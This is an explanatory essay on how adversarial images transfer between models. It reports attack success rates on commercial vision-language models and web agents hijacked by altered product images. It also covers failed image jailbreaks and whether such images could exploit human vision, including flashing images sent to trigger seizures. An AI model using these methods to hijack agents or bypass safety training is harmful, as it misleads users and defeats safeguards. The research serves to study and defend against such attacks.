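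Fitting a perturbation to more networks helps it fool a network that wasn't used to make it, because averaging the networks' gradients keeps what they share and shrinks what is peculiar to each. For example, suppose that every network's gradient has a part common to all networks and a private part ten times as long, and that the private parts are unrelated. Averaging over $k$ networks leaves the common part unchanged and shrinks the private part by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. With four networks the private part is five times as long as the common part, and with 100 the two are equal.

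In this example, the gradients of any two networks would look almost unrelated, with a cosine of about 0.01. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, who found that their networks' gradients were nearly at right angles to each other, yet the boundaries around the correct label lined up well.

They also tried the images on Clarifai, a commercial labelling service whose training data they didn't know and whose labels differed from ImageNet's. Of the targeted images made with four networks, 18% got a label close to the intended one, against 2% of those made with a single network. (The team judged closeness by eye.)

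*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that success on held-out classifiers rises predictably with the number of surrogates. Their variety probably matters too. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from adding surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights.

### Averaging over views

The same reasoning works for the conditions in which the target sees the image. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops working when a camera tilts or the light changes. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) by optimising the average result over random changes of view:

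$$\max_{X_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \big[ \log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(X_{adv})) \big]$$

Each $t$ is one transformation, such as a rotation, a rescaling or a change of brightness, drawn from a chosen range $T$. Only effects that survive most of the transformations add up. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how the team treated the entire process of viewing a solid object as one such transformation, and 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles. The attack was white-box because the attackers knew the model, and they used the averaging to make up for not knowing the viewpoint.

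But averaging over views also helps attacks on unknown models, presumably because a pattern that works only at exact pixel positions often works only on one network. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), perturbations computed on four undefended networks to withstand small shifts fooled eight defended networks 82% of the time on average.

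Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, give the clearest account of what the averaging does. They computed gradients for random crops of one picture on modern image networks, which cut a picture into a fixed grid of patches. Moving a crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. Once two crops overlapped by less than 80%, their gradients had a cosine below 0.1, though most of the pixels were the same. The team treats each crop's gradient as a common direction plus a part specific to that crop. If the specific parts have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\bar\rho$, then averaging $K$ crops gives

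$$\text{Var} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

More crops shrink the first term but not the second. With a correlation of 0.1, ten crops cut the variance to at most 19% of its original value and a hundred crops to 11%, so the first ten provide most of the reduction. When the team removed the averaging from its attack, success on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 68% to 57%.

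An attacker could average over a person's eye movements and viewing distance in the same way.

### Matching internal features

A person has no list of 1,000 labels, and neither does a chatbot that describes pictures in sentences. Attackers of such systems aim instead at an embedding, the list of numbers by which a network represents the content of a picture. They alter picture $X$ until a surrogate represents it much as it represents some other picture:

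$$\max_{X_{adv}} \; \cos\big( f(X_{adv}),\, f(X_{\text{target}}) \big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert X_{adv} - X \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The surrogate $f$ is usually a version of CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with their captions. CLIP's embedding of an image describes much more than a single label does, including the setting and the action as well as the main object. It also doesn't depend on the target system having a particular set of answers. Since many systems learned from similar captioned photographs, a change that makes CLIP's embedding more like that of a dog may well have a similar effect in other systems.

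Matching features is not enough by itself. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, an early attack that matched the features of one encoder succeeded at most 3% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The attacks that do well also use several encoders and many crops.

### Searching with queries alone

An attacker who can submit images and read off a score can also estimate the gradient by trial. Raise one pixel value by a small amount $h$, note the loss, lower it by the same amount and note the loss again:

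$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th value. A full-size photograph has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries. Changing many pixels at once in random directions gives a rougher estimate for far fewer.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) notes that this method is attractive because the target needn't resemble any surrogate. The search keeps whatever works on that target, including weaknesses that no other system has. Its drawback is the number of queries, which surrogates can reduce. The 2022 attack used 20 surrogates and adjusted the weight of each based on the target's answers, so it searched over 20 numbers instead of 150,528. Targeted attacks on various classifiers took about three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than earlier methods needed.

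An attacker can also use queries to build a surrogate. According to Liu and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues collected a target's answers to a set of images, trained a surrogate network on those answers, and used it to attack services run by Amazon, Google and MetaMind.

### Results on current vision-language models

Most of the recent work is on attacking vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. Zhao and colleagues tested commercial models without access to their internals, using publicly available image encoders as surrogates. For each pair of images, they altered one photograph so that the model would describe it as the other. At ε = 16, on a scale of 255, the attack succeeded on 60% of 100 pairs for GPT-6 Astra, 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a set of 1,000 pairs, the figures for the two OpenAI models were 53% and 52%.

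The team also varied the budget, and separately asked people to pick out the altered pictures:

| Budget (ε) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 | Altered images that people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 20% | 20% | 57% | not tested |
| 8 | 44% | 51% | 69% | 98% | 27.4% |
| 16 | 68% | 64% | 94% | 100% | 42% |

These rates are less exact than they look. For the smaller model GPT-6 Luna at ε = 16, Zhao and colleagues report 76% in one comparison and 58% in another. The rates also depend heavily on how success is measured. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model compare the descriptions of the two pictures, and set the threshold for success at a similarity score of 0.3. In a stricter test, the answer had to contain every keyword that people had chosen for the target picture. GPT-6 Astra's answers passed it 20% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's 48%. *Frequency-Domain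 Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) raised the similarity threshold to 0.9, and four older attacks then scored 0% on all six standard commercial models in the comparison.

In the human test, ten groups looked at 50 pictures, half of them altered, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They wrongly flagged 2% of the clean pictures in the ε = 16 test and about 7% in the ε = 8 test, so they could often tell that something was off, though they missed most of the altered images. The groups did not have to say what the pictures showed, so the test measured how visible the perturbations were, but not whether they pushed anyone towards seeing the target. The team did notice that successful perturbations tended to contain clearer shapes related to the target picture, which bears on that second question.

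Other black-box attacks give similar figures. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 1,000 pairs. Newer models are not reliably harder to attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), the rate was 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. The images can also fool chatbots used through their ordinary browser pages. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), whose attack used the target's responses to guide the transfer, shows selected examples in which chatbots from three companies describe a panda as a dog. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) cautions that such rates hold for the models tested and may not hold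 for every other model.

Attacks on web agents, which are AI systems that browse and click on a user's behalf, show how much access to the model matters. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, designed their images with white-box access to the agents' code and models. They altered a single picture on a page, such as a product thumbnail, and at ε = 16 the agents clicked on the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases on average. The images worked 81% to 94% of the time on models closely related to the one they were made for, and 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models with a different architecture. Even where the clicks rarely changed, the attack made the attacker's intended command more probable. Section 2 raised the possibility of the same pattern in people, who may lean slightly towards the machine's answer without changing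 their own.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, attacked web agents without access to their internals. Each page offered eight items that suited the request. Altering only the picture raised the rate at which the agent picked the attacker's item from 11.8% to 18.8% for GPT-4.1, and from 6.5% to 25.3% for Qwen-2.5-VL. Changing what a model took the picture to show was much easier than changing its choice. The same kind of perturbation, at half the budget used by Han and colleagues, succeeded in 30% to 70% of cases across four models, for example by making a model identify an apple as an orange. These figures include descriptions that merely dropped the original object.

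### When transfer fails

Some attempts to transfer images between vision-language models have failed almost completely. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) searched for images that would make any of over 40 open models go along with harmful requests. They could always find an image that worked on the models they had optimised it against, whether one or eight. These images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. They transferred only between nearly identical models, such as versions of one model with slightly different training. Gupta and colleagues note that a second team independently found the same. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that a serious effort failed to find transferable images, not that such images cannot exist.

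*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports a similar drop for models that screen pictures for unsafe content. Images computed to make a harmless picture look unsafe worked 75.6% to 85.9% of the time with white-box access, and 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on other screening models. The paper attributes the drop to the models' different image encoders.

Gupta and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Networks trained on similar data learn to give similar answers to the same input, but each has its own internal code. Their proof compares two networks that compute exactly the same function, where the internal numbers of one are a random rotation of the other's. Any change to the pixels then has the same effect on both. A change made directly to the first network's internal numbers, and copied into the second, usually does almost nothing. With $H$ internal numbers, the typical size of its effect,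 as a fraction of the original effect, is

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

which is 3.5% for $H$ = 512, and it is as likely to push the wrong way as the right way. The team found the same contrast in ten trained image classifiers. They suggest that in a vision-language model, where engineers have attached an image encoder to an existing language model, a picture acts on the language part like an internal change, "akin to a Neuralink implant in a human brain".

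The attacks with success rates of 60% and more may have transferred better because they changed what a picture appeared to show, which is largely the same across encoders trained on captioned photographs. The attacks on safety training had to control what a language model does next, and models may have little in common in that respect. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the screening attack may have failed partly because each image was fitted to a single model. If the explanation is right, an attacker who works on surrogates is more likely to change what people see than what they do.

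An attack on a person through a picture changes the input, and attacks of this kind can transfer between systems. But the proof by Gupta and colleagues assumes that both systems give the same answer to every possible image, and people and classifiers don't.

### Three routes to a person

The simplest method is to optimise an image on classifiers and then show it to people. This takes a varied set of models and computing time, but no data from the people themselves. It depends on classifiers and human vision responding to some of the same features. Ensembles, averaging over views and a simulated retina can all favour these shared features, but they can't create them. The effects measured on people so far are small biases.

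An attacker can instead build a surrogate of the person, much as Papernot and colleagues built substitutes for commercial services. The attacker collects recordings of brain activity, or ratings such as how pleasant a picture is, from people viewing many images, then fits a model to the data and follows its gradient. The model must be accurate for images unlike any it was fitted to, because optimisation tends towards extremes, where a model's errors are easy to mistake for real effects. If the data come from other people, the target must also resemble them. Researchers have designed images this way for monkey neurons and regions of the human brain.

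The remaining method needs no model. The attacker shows someone images, records the responses, and keeps changing the images in whatever way produces more of the desired response. This could find weaknesses that only people have, or only one person has. It needs many responses, each quick to measure. At one answer per second, estimating a single gradient pixel by pixel would take more than 83 hours. Human answers are also noisy. Distinguishing a 52% preference from chance, at two standard errors, takes about 2,500 answers, and the viewer may tire or get used to the images before then. A practical search would have to vary a few dozen properties of an image, as the 20-surrogate attack did, rather than individual pixels.

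This kind of search can be powerful when responses are easy to get. Jiang and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite an item's listing, then revise it again based on which item the agent picked. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, this raised the attacker's item to 59% of choices among films and 67% among shop products, compared with 12.5% for random choice.

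## What would count as exploiting a person's perception

In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, an AI model rewrote a film's listing until GPT-4.1 usually picked that film. The rewritten listing may have been an attack, or it may just have been a good advertisement. The same doubt comes up constantly with pictures made for people, because photographers, advertisers and film-makers nearly always want to affect the viewer. Anyone who claims that optimised images could exploit human perception therefore needs a standard for exploitation that ordinary influence doesn't meet.

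### A definition that rules people out

Popular accounts describe an adversarial example as a change that people don't notice but that fools a machine. Let $h$ be the person's answer, $f$ the machine's answer, $x$ the original picture, $\delta$ the change and $y$ the correct label. The popular definition then requires

$$h(x+\delta) = y \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x+\delta) \neq y$$

If a person takes the machine's place, so that $f$ becomes $h$, a single image would have to make that person give both the right and the wrong answer, which is impossible.

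Elsayed and colleagues avoid this by allowing visible changes and judging answers against the unaltered picture's label. In practice their repair compares a hurried viewer with an unhurried one:

$$h_{\text{brief}}(x+\delta) \neq y \qquad \text{while} \qquad h_{\text{long}}(x+\delta) = y$$

A hurried viewer's answer counts as a mistake if an unhurried viewer confirms that the picture still shows what it did before it was altered. This comparison no longer works if the unhurried viewer's answer changes too. Elsayed and colleagues accept this, and write that anyone who wants to fool people who have unlimited time will need a better source of truth than human labels.

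Suppose a stronger perturbation makes everyone who sees a photograph of a dog call it a cat, however long they look. They may have been tricked, since the camera pointed at a dog and "cat" is a wrong answer about where the photograph came from. But the attacker may simply have drawn a cat, and someone who paints over a portrait of a dog until it shows a cat hasn't deceived the people who then see a cat. Elsayed and colleagues contrast this kind of case with the question of whether a number is prime, which has a right answer whatever people think. An altered photograph probably no longer corresponds to any physical scene, and they call it philosophically difficult to say what such an image really shows.

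Judging answers by the original label gives odd results when the change to an image is large. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack by looking for big, obvious changes that don't alter a classifier's correct answer. Small colour photographs became coloured noise, but the classifier still gave the original label with almost full confidence. By the original-label rule, the classifier is right about these pictures and a person who can't see anything in them is wrong, yet it would be strange to say that the person has been fooled.

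The difficulty eases when the question is about something outside the picture. Changing the pixels can't alter which animal was in the garden, so a doctored photograph can mislead people about that permanently. If the question is what the picture looks like, the settled agreement of viewers is almost the only answer, so a designer who shifts that agreement has changed the picture rather than misled anyone. Feelings are harder still, because a photograph has no correct degree of pleasantness.

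### Four tests

Since no single definition handles all these cases, it is more useful to ask four separate questions about any image that might exploit people:

1. Did the designer choose the direction of the response in advance?
2. Is the change small by a neutral measure, one that doesn't depend on how viewers respond?
3. Would the viewer reject the response after a longer look, or after learning how the picture was made?
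4. Does the picture work on most people?

Whether people's answers move in the intended direction distinguishes steering their perception from impairing it. To show steering, an experimenter has to aim similar image changes at different answers and find that people's answers shift toward the intended ones.

The question about rejection resolves the case of a dog photograph altered so that everyone calls it a cat. A viewer could be shown the original beside the altered version and told what happened. They were misled if they reply "then there was a dog, and I was wrong", but they are correctly describing a new picture if they reply "perhaps, but this one shows a cat". The question also applies to feelings. Someone who learns that a designer tuned a portrait to look trustworthy might decide to disregard their first impression, or might go on feeling the trust and wish they didn't. In both cases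 they reject the response, whereas someone who enjoys a film score after learning exactly how it works does not.

A picture that works on only one person still exploits that person, and Sohl-Dickstein's worry about a personalised feed concerns this case. But an effect confined to a few people is poor evidence of a general weakness in human vision. An average can hide how many people are affected. If 52% of answers in a two-way choice are the ones the attacker wanted, everyone may be two percentage points more likely than chance to give that answer, or 4% of people may give it every time while the other 96% guess.

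A perturbation can influence people's choices without causing a mistake. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an altered photograph as carrying a predominant signal from the object and a subordinate one from the perturbation. In several of their experiments, people saw two altered copies of one photograph and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. Neither choice contradicted what the photograph showed. If people consistently favoured one copy, a small change had influenced them in a chosen direction. But they held no false belief that they could later reject. The result is evidence that human vision picks up the perturbation, but this alone does not make it an exploit.

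### How large a small change is

Researchers who test people measure the perturbation budget on different scales, so the numbers are easy to misread. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each made up of 150,528 values from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). It limited the ℓ2 length of the change, mostly to 30 or less. Veerabadran and colleagues instead limited the change to any single value, on a scale from 0 to 255, and their smallest limit in the paired experiments was 2.

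To compare the two, spread a length of 30 evenly over all the values and convert it to grey levels:

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \times 255 \approx 19.7$$

An ℓ2 budget of 30 therefore allows an average change of about 20 levels per value. (The average here is the root mean square, which gives large changes extra weight.) In the other direction, if every value moves by 2 levels, the length of the whole change is about 3. The same conversion works for other budgets:

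| Change to a 224 × 224 colour picture | ℓ2 length, values from 0 to 1 | Average change per value, levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | at most 3 | at most 2 |
| ε = 16 | at most 24 | at most 16 |
| ℓ2 budget of 30 | 30 | about 20 |
| ε = 32 | at most 49 | at most 32 |
| Typical difference between two ImageNet photographs | about 130 | about 85 |
| Black picture to white picture | 388 | 255 |

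So changes described as small in two experiments may differ in size by a factor of ten. According to Gaziv and colleagues, studies of attacks on machines typically use changes of length 3 or less. A change of length 30 spread evenly over only a tenth of the values would move each of them by about 62 levels, which is easy to see on a plain background.

Pixel distance is neutral but a poor guide to appearance. Moving a finely textured photograph one pixel to the left produces a large ℓ2 change that nobody would notice. The same problem appears in Borji's experiment, which compared optimised changes to the small colour photographs with random noise of exactly the same ℓ2 length. A second network, standing in for a human viewer, still recognised about 49% of the optimised pictures but only about 15% of the noisy ones. In a pilot with five volunteers, people did worse than the attacked classifier,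 but the pilot was too small to compare optimised changes with noise.

A better yardstick is how a change of the same length affects people when it hasn't been optimised. Gaziv and colleagues used this comparison to choose their limit in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. According to their supplement, people sorting pictures into nine animal categories got 11.6% of the clean pictures wrong and 13.4% of those with random noise of length up to 30, a difference well within the margin of error. Blending a picture towards a real photograph of another category, within the same limit, didn't make people report that category either.

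By this standard, the direction of a change matters far more than its length. Gaziv and colleagues computed perturbations on robust classifiers, and these often changed what people reported. At a length of 20, the effect was about as strong when the picture was shown for 800 milliseconds as for 200, though 800 milliseconds is still much shorter than an unhurried look. Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations on standard classifiers, and these could be larger, at ε = 32, but generally didn't change an unhurried viewer's answer.

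### Illusions

Visual illusions are a precedent for a picture that misleads nearly everyone, and a recent experiment compared people, monkeys and networks on one of them. If you watch something drift to the right for a while, a still object you look at next seems to sit slightly to the left of its true position. This form of the motion aftereffect suits a comparison with machines because the picture of the object doesn't change, so any shift must come from the viewer.

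In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object* (2026), Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues had 22 people fix their eyes on the centre of a screen while stripes drifted left or right. The stripes ran for 30 seconds at first and for 3 seconds at a time after that. Then a picture of an object appeared for a tenth of a second, and the participants clicked where they thought its centre had been. The clicks landed 0.20 degrees of visual angle too far left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees too far right after leftward motion. These shifts were small compared with the pictures, which were 8 degrees wide.

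The monkeys only watched, so nobody knows what they perceived. The team recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway, and fitted a linear model to estimate an object's position from neural activity recorded before the monkeys saw any drifting stripes. The model placed objects 0.71 degrees too far left when applied to activity recorded after rightward motion, and 0.14 degrees too far right after leftward motion. The second shift was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the monkey evidence clearly supports the illusion only after rightward motion.

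The effect was almost absent in the networks. The gap between the two motion conditions was 0.33 degrees in people and 0.84 degrees in the monkey recordings, but at most 0.002 degrees in five image classifiers, even after the team made the units' responses weaken over time as they did in the monkeys' neurons. SlowFast, a network trained on video, shifted by 0.019 degrees, and a network with internal feedback didn't shift measurably. The SlowFast result may depend on details of the test. An earlier conference abstract from York University is titled *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models*, which suggests that SlowFast showed the bias in that study.

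The team could produce the shift in networks only by estimating how motion had altered the monkeys' neural activity and applying the same transformation to the networks' internal values. This shows that a network's features can carry the bias, but not that any network would develop it on its own.

*Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (Neuroscience News, 2026), which covers the study published in *Current Biology* in October, describes such illusions as signs of efficient computation rather than engineering defects. That doesn't rule out exploiting them, since software attacks often abuse features that are useful in normal operation.

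The motion aftereffect meets some of the tests well. The designer chooses the direction of the shift by choosing the direction of the stripes. A viewer who learned the object's true position would also reject their answer, though the object might still look displaced. Whether the change is small depends on whether one counts the moving stripes, which the viewer must first watch for half a minute and would easily notice. The picture of the object itself doesn't change. It is less certain from this study that the effect works on most people, because the significance tests treated the 40 pictures as the sample and averaged over the participants.

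An attacker who optimised images on these networks would never discover the motion aftereffect, because the networks don't have it. People can therefore have weaknesses that such a surrogate doesn't reveal. Networks and brains do share some illusions, though. The fly model of Garcia-Duran and colleagues failed through the same inverted motion signal that the reverse-phi illusion produces in people. Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, also use networks to investigate why the coloured rings in Rotating Snakes, a still picture, seem to turn. Vision scientists have not agreed on an explanation.

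Rotating Snakes comes closer to an exploit than the motion aftereffect does, because the viewer needs no preparation. But it only makes things seem to move, and nobody can adjust it to make a dog look like a cat or a stranger look honest.

### Metamers and visual anagrams

Metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same. Colour screens depend on them. The eye has three types of colour-sensitive cell, so a mixture of red and green light can produce the same three responses as pure yellow light, and both look yellow. Elsayed and colleagues mention more elaborate metamers by Freeman and Simoncelli, who used a model similar to an image-recognition network to compute pictures that people can't tell apart when they see them briefly without moving their eyes.

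A metamer is roughly the opposite of an adversarial example. With $h$ now standing for everything the viewer perceives, rather than a single label:

$$\text{metamer: } \; x' \text{ far from } x, \;\; h(x') = h(x) \qquad\qquad \text{adversarial example: } \; x' \text{ near } x, \;\; h(x') \neq h(x)$$

Metamers show what information a visual system discards. An adversarial example has to make the system respond to something, preferably too strongly. A faint attack on a machine involves both, because the original photograph and the altered one are nearly metamers for a person but completely different for the classifier. Researchers can also compute metamers for a network and check whether people recognise them, which tests whether the network and people discard the same information.

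Metamers give an unusual mix of results on the tests. The designer chooses the response, but the only one available is "no difference", so a metamer could hide a change from someone but can't give them an idea the designer has chosen. The physical change can be huge. Viewers of Freeman and Simoncelli's pictures would reject the response once they moved their eyes, and viewers of the yellow would reject it once they measured the light.

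A visual anagram is a still image that shows one thing when upright and another when turned, both chosen by its maker. A diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, can produce one if every step has to fit one description in the first orientation and a second description in the other.

People remember and notice animals differently from boots or sofas, but animals also differ from these objects in shape and texture, so it was hard to say whether animacy (looking like a living creature) or these lower-level features mattered. In *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) addressed this problem with anagrams, images that can look like an animal in one orientation and an object in the other while almost all the lower-level features stay the same. In eight preregistered experiments, they found that animacy itself affects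 what people hold in visual memory and where they direct their attention.

Computed images can therefore determine what people see, which in turn affects memory and attention, and this gives some support to the worry about exploitation. But an anagram doesn't fool anybody, because the picture really does show both things, and viewers who learn how it works have no reason to take their answer back. The size test also has a weakness here, because whether turning a picture counts as a small change depends entirely on the measure. The collection of pixels stays exactly the same, but every pixel moves to a new place, so the ℓ2 change can be as large as the difference between two unrelated photographs.

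### Flashing pictures and seizures

On a December evening in 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television alternated large areas of red and blue 12 times a second, for 4 to 6 seconds depending on the account. According to *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024), 685 children went to hospital. More people sought medical help after news programmes showed the clip again later that evening. An official report concluded that over 10% of viewers had symptoms such as headache or dizziness. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76% of the people who had seizures had never had one before.

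Photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing light or bold patterns trigger seizures, is the clearest case of images on an ordinary screen harming people regardless of what they believe or want. Jordan and Vanderheiden describe two conditions for a seizure. The image has to stimulate a large enough group of neurons in the visual cortex, so a flash that fills the screen is more dangerous than a small one. Those neurons also have to fire in a sufficiently regular, synchronised rhythm. Steady flashing sets up this rhythm, and in photosensitive people the mechanisms that normally stop it from spreading may be impaired.

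Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022) point out in their review, *Visually sensitive seizures*, that much about the cause of photosensitivity remains unclear. It runs in families, and researchers have linked it to several genes. The visual cortex and connected regions are unusually excitable in people with light-triggered seizures. Flashes are most dangerous at about 15 to 20 a second, though any rate from 3 to 60 can carry some risk.

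A picture can trigger seizures without flashing. The first report of pattern-triggered seizures, from 1953, described a boy who had them when he looked at striped curtains or his father's tie. A study of 73 pattern-sensitive patients at the Mayo Clinic found that 60% had had generalised convulsions by the time they came to the clinic. In *Visually-provoked seizures*, Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) advise designers to avoid bright patterns that flash 10 to 20 times a second, and moving or still stripes with about 1 to 8 repeats per degree of visual angle.

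Flashing lights can cause seizures in photosensitive people, and this effect is about as well replicated as any in the study of vision. Doctors diagnose photosensitivity by flashing lights at different rates while recording a patient's brain activity, so clinics routinely repeat the basic experiment. New triggers also keep appearing. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*, a case report from 2025, describes two children who had seizures from novelty pens with flashing red lights. At least one of these seizures revealed unrecognised epilepsy.

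The condition is rare, though, with a usual estimate of 1 in 4,000 people. Estimates of how many people show an abnormal brain response to flashing light, with or without seizures, range from 0.3% to 8%. Photosensitivity is most common between the ages of 8 and 25, and is 1.5 to 2 times as common in females as in males. The headaches and dizziness among *Pokémon* viewers suggest that strong flicker is unpleasant for more people than this, but symptoms that people report after an alarming news story are weaker evidence than a seizure.

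Television regulators had started to act before 1997. In 1993 a British advertisement for instant noodles caused seizures in at least three people, and the first British guidelines followed. The British regulator drew up its rules with medical advice, as ITC's *Guidance Note for Licensees on Flashing Images and Regular Patterns in Television* (2001) explains. After the *Pokémon* broadcast, regulators added red flashes to the list of hazards. Today's main guidelines are broadly similar. A sequence counts as potentially hazardous if it meets three conditions at once:

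- The brightness changes by more than 20 candelas per square metre while the darker state is below 160, or the colour flashes to or from a strong red. (The guidelines for web pages assume a screen that reaches 200.)
- There are more than three flashes in a second.
- The flashing covers a large enough area, such as a quarter of the screen.

The cartoon flashed at four times the rate these rules permit. Its brightness changed by about 25 candelas per square metre, barely over today's threshold, so the colour probably caused much of the harm.

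The limits seem to work. Japan had fewer seizures attributed to television after it introduced them. One modelling study estimated that if programmes met the 2001 British guidelines, only 0.1% of the people who respond to the strongest flicker on a 60-inch television would still be at risk. That estimate assumes that brightness, rate and area contribute independently, which experiments have hardly tested. But Jordan and Vanderheiden counted 30 broadcasts that breached the British rules between 2005 and 2021, and 80% of those cases began with complaints from viewers.

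Attackers have deliberately used flashing images to trigger seizures. In 2008 people posted flashing animations on forums run by the Epilepsy Foundation, and others sent them to epilepsy charities' followers on Twitter in 2019 and 2020. The journalist Kurt Eichenwald had a seizure after opening a message that contained a threat and a flashing image. People can't rely on looking away, because it takes at least 160 milliseconds to react, and a screen at 60 frames a second shows nine frames in that time. In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send flashing images to someone with epilepsy in order to harm them.

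These attacks meet the test of direction in a limited sense, because the sender can deliberately cause a seizure but can't choose any other response. The victim would certainly reject the response, but that wouldn't stop the seizure. Flashing images fail the other two tests, because the flashing is obvious and most people are immune.

Photosensitive seizures show a severe weakness in a small group of people, with a single outcome. They don't show that human vision has a general weakness of the kind that classifiers have. Seizures are also evidence that a picture can affect people without persuading them of anything.

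Researchers found this weakness by varying one property at a time, such as brightness or flash rate, and recording how patients responded. They searched over only a handful of properties and used no surrogate model or gradient. Because so few properties matter, software can screen for them, and TikTok already does this for uploaded videos. Screening for a faint perturbation spread over 150,528 values would be much harder, because no short list of properties describes all the harmful directions.

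### Supernormal stimuli

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated imitation that gets a stronger response than the natural thing. The idea comes mainly from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot. In experiments published in 1950, Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that newly hatched chicks pecked at a thin red rod with white bands about a quarter more often than at a realistic model of a gull's head, even though the rod looks nothing like a gull to a person. Tinbergen also described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own.

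The usual explanation is that the chick responds to a few simple features, such as redness, contrast and a long thin shape, and that its response keeps growing as those features are exaggerated beyond anything found on a real gull. Natural selection did not act against this tendency, because chicks in a nest don't encounter banded red rods.

In 2009 the biologist Carel ten Cate showed that Tinbergen's well-known figures on the colour of the spot included a correction that later retellings left out. Tinbergen had shown the red-spotted model far more often than the others, so the chicks had probably grown tired of it. When ten Cate and colleagues repeated the test with a fairer design, newly hatched chicks preferred red. Their result supports the preference for red spots, but they didn't directly repeat the test with the rod.

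The rod does well on direction and reach, because the designer decides what behaviour to provoke and the rod works on ordinary chicks rather than a susceptible few. It fails on size, since a banded rod differs greatly from a gull's head. The test of rejection doesn't apply, because a chick can't say whether it regrets pecking.

The evidence for people is much weaker. Writers often call sweets, cosmetics and large-eyed cartoon characters supernormal stimuli, mostly by analogy with the gulls. Experimenters who have exaggerated a natural feature, such as the big eyes and high forehead of a baby's face, have mainly measured ratings rather than behaviour. Most viewers would also happily stand by a higher rating for cuteness.

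Still, the "superstimuli" that Sohl-Dickstein fears are closer to Tinbergen's experiment with gull chicks than to the faint perturbation. Tinbergen's rod didn't have to stay close to any original, and he found it by watching how the chicks responded. A system that generates video and records what viewers do could try far more exaggerations than Tinbergen could build by hand. It would succeed only where a human response keeps growing as a feature goes beyond its natural range. Many responses may not keep growing, since faces with ever larger eyes soon start to look wrong.

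## What perturbations from standard classifiers do to human judgements

In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues ran the first thorough test of whether perturbations computed on ordinary networks affect people. They designed the experiment to favour the attack as much as possible, so that they could detect even a subtle effect.

### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

The team attacked ten ImageNet networks at once. Each network received the picture through a simulated retina, which blurred it more and more towards its edges. To combine the networks, the team used a geometric mean of their probabilities:

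$$P_{\text{ens}}(y \mid X) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \log P_k(y \mid X)\Big)$$

A geometric mean is low if any one network gives a low probability. If one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.45 but the geometric mean is only 0.03. The perturbation therefore had to work on every network, and the team kept only the pictures that fooled all ten. With a budget of ε = 32, the perturbations were visible. They also fooled two held-out networks 57% to 89% of the time.

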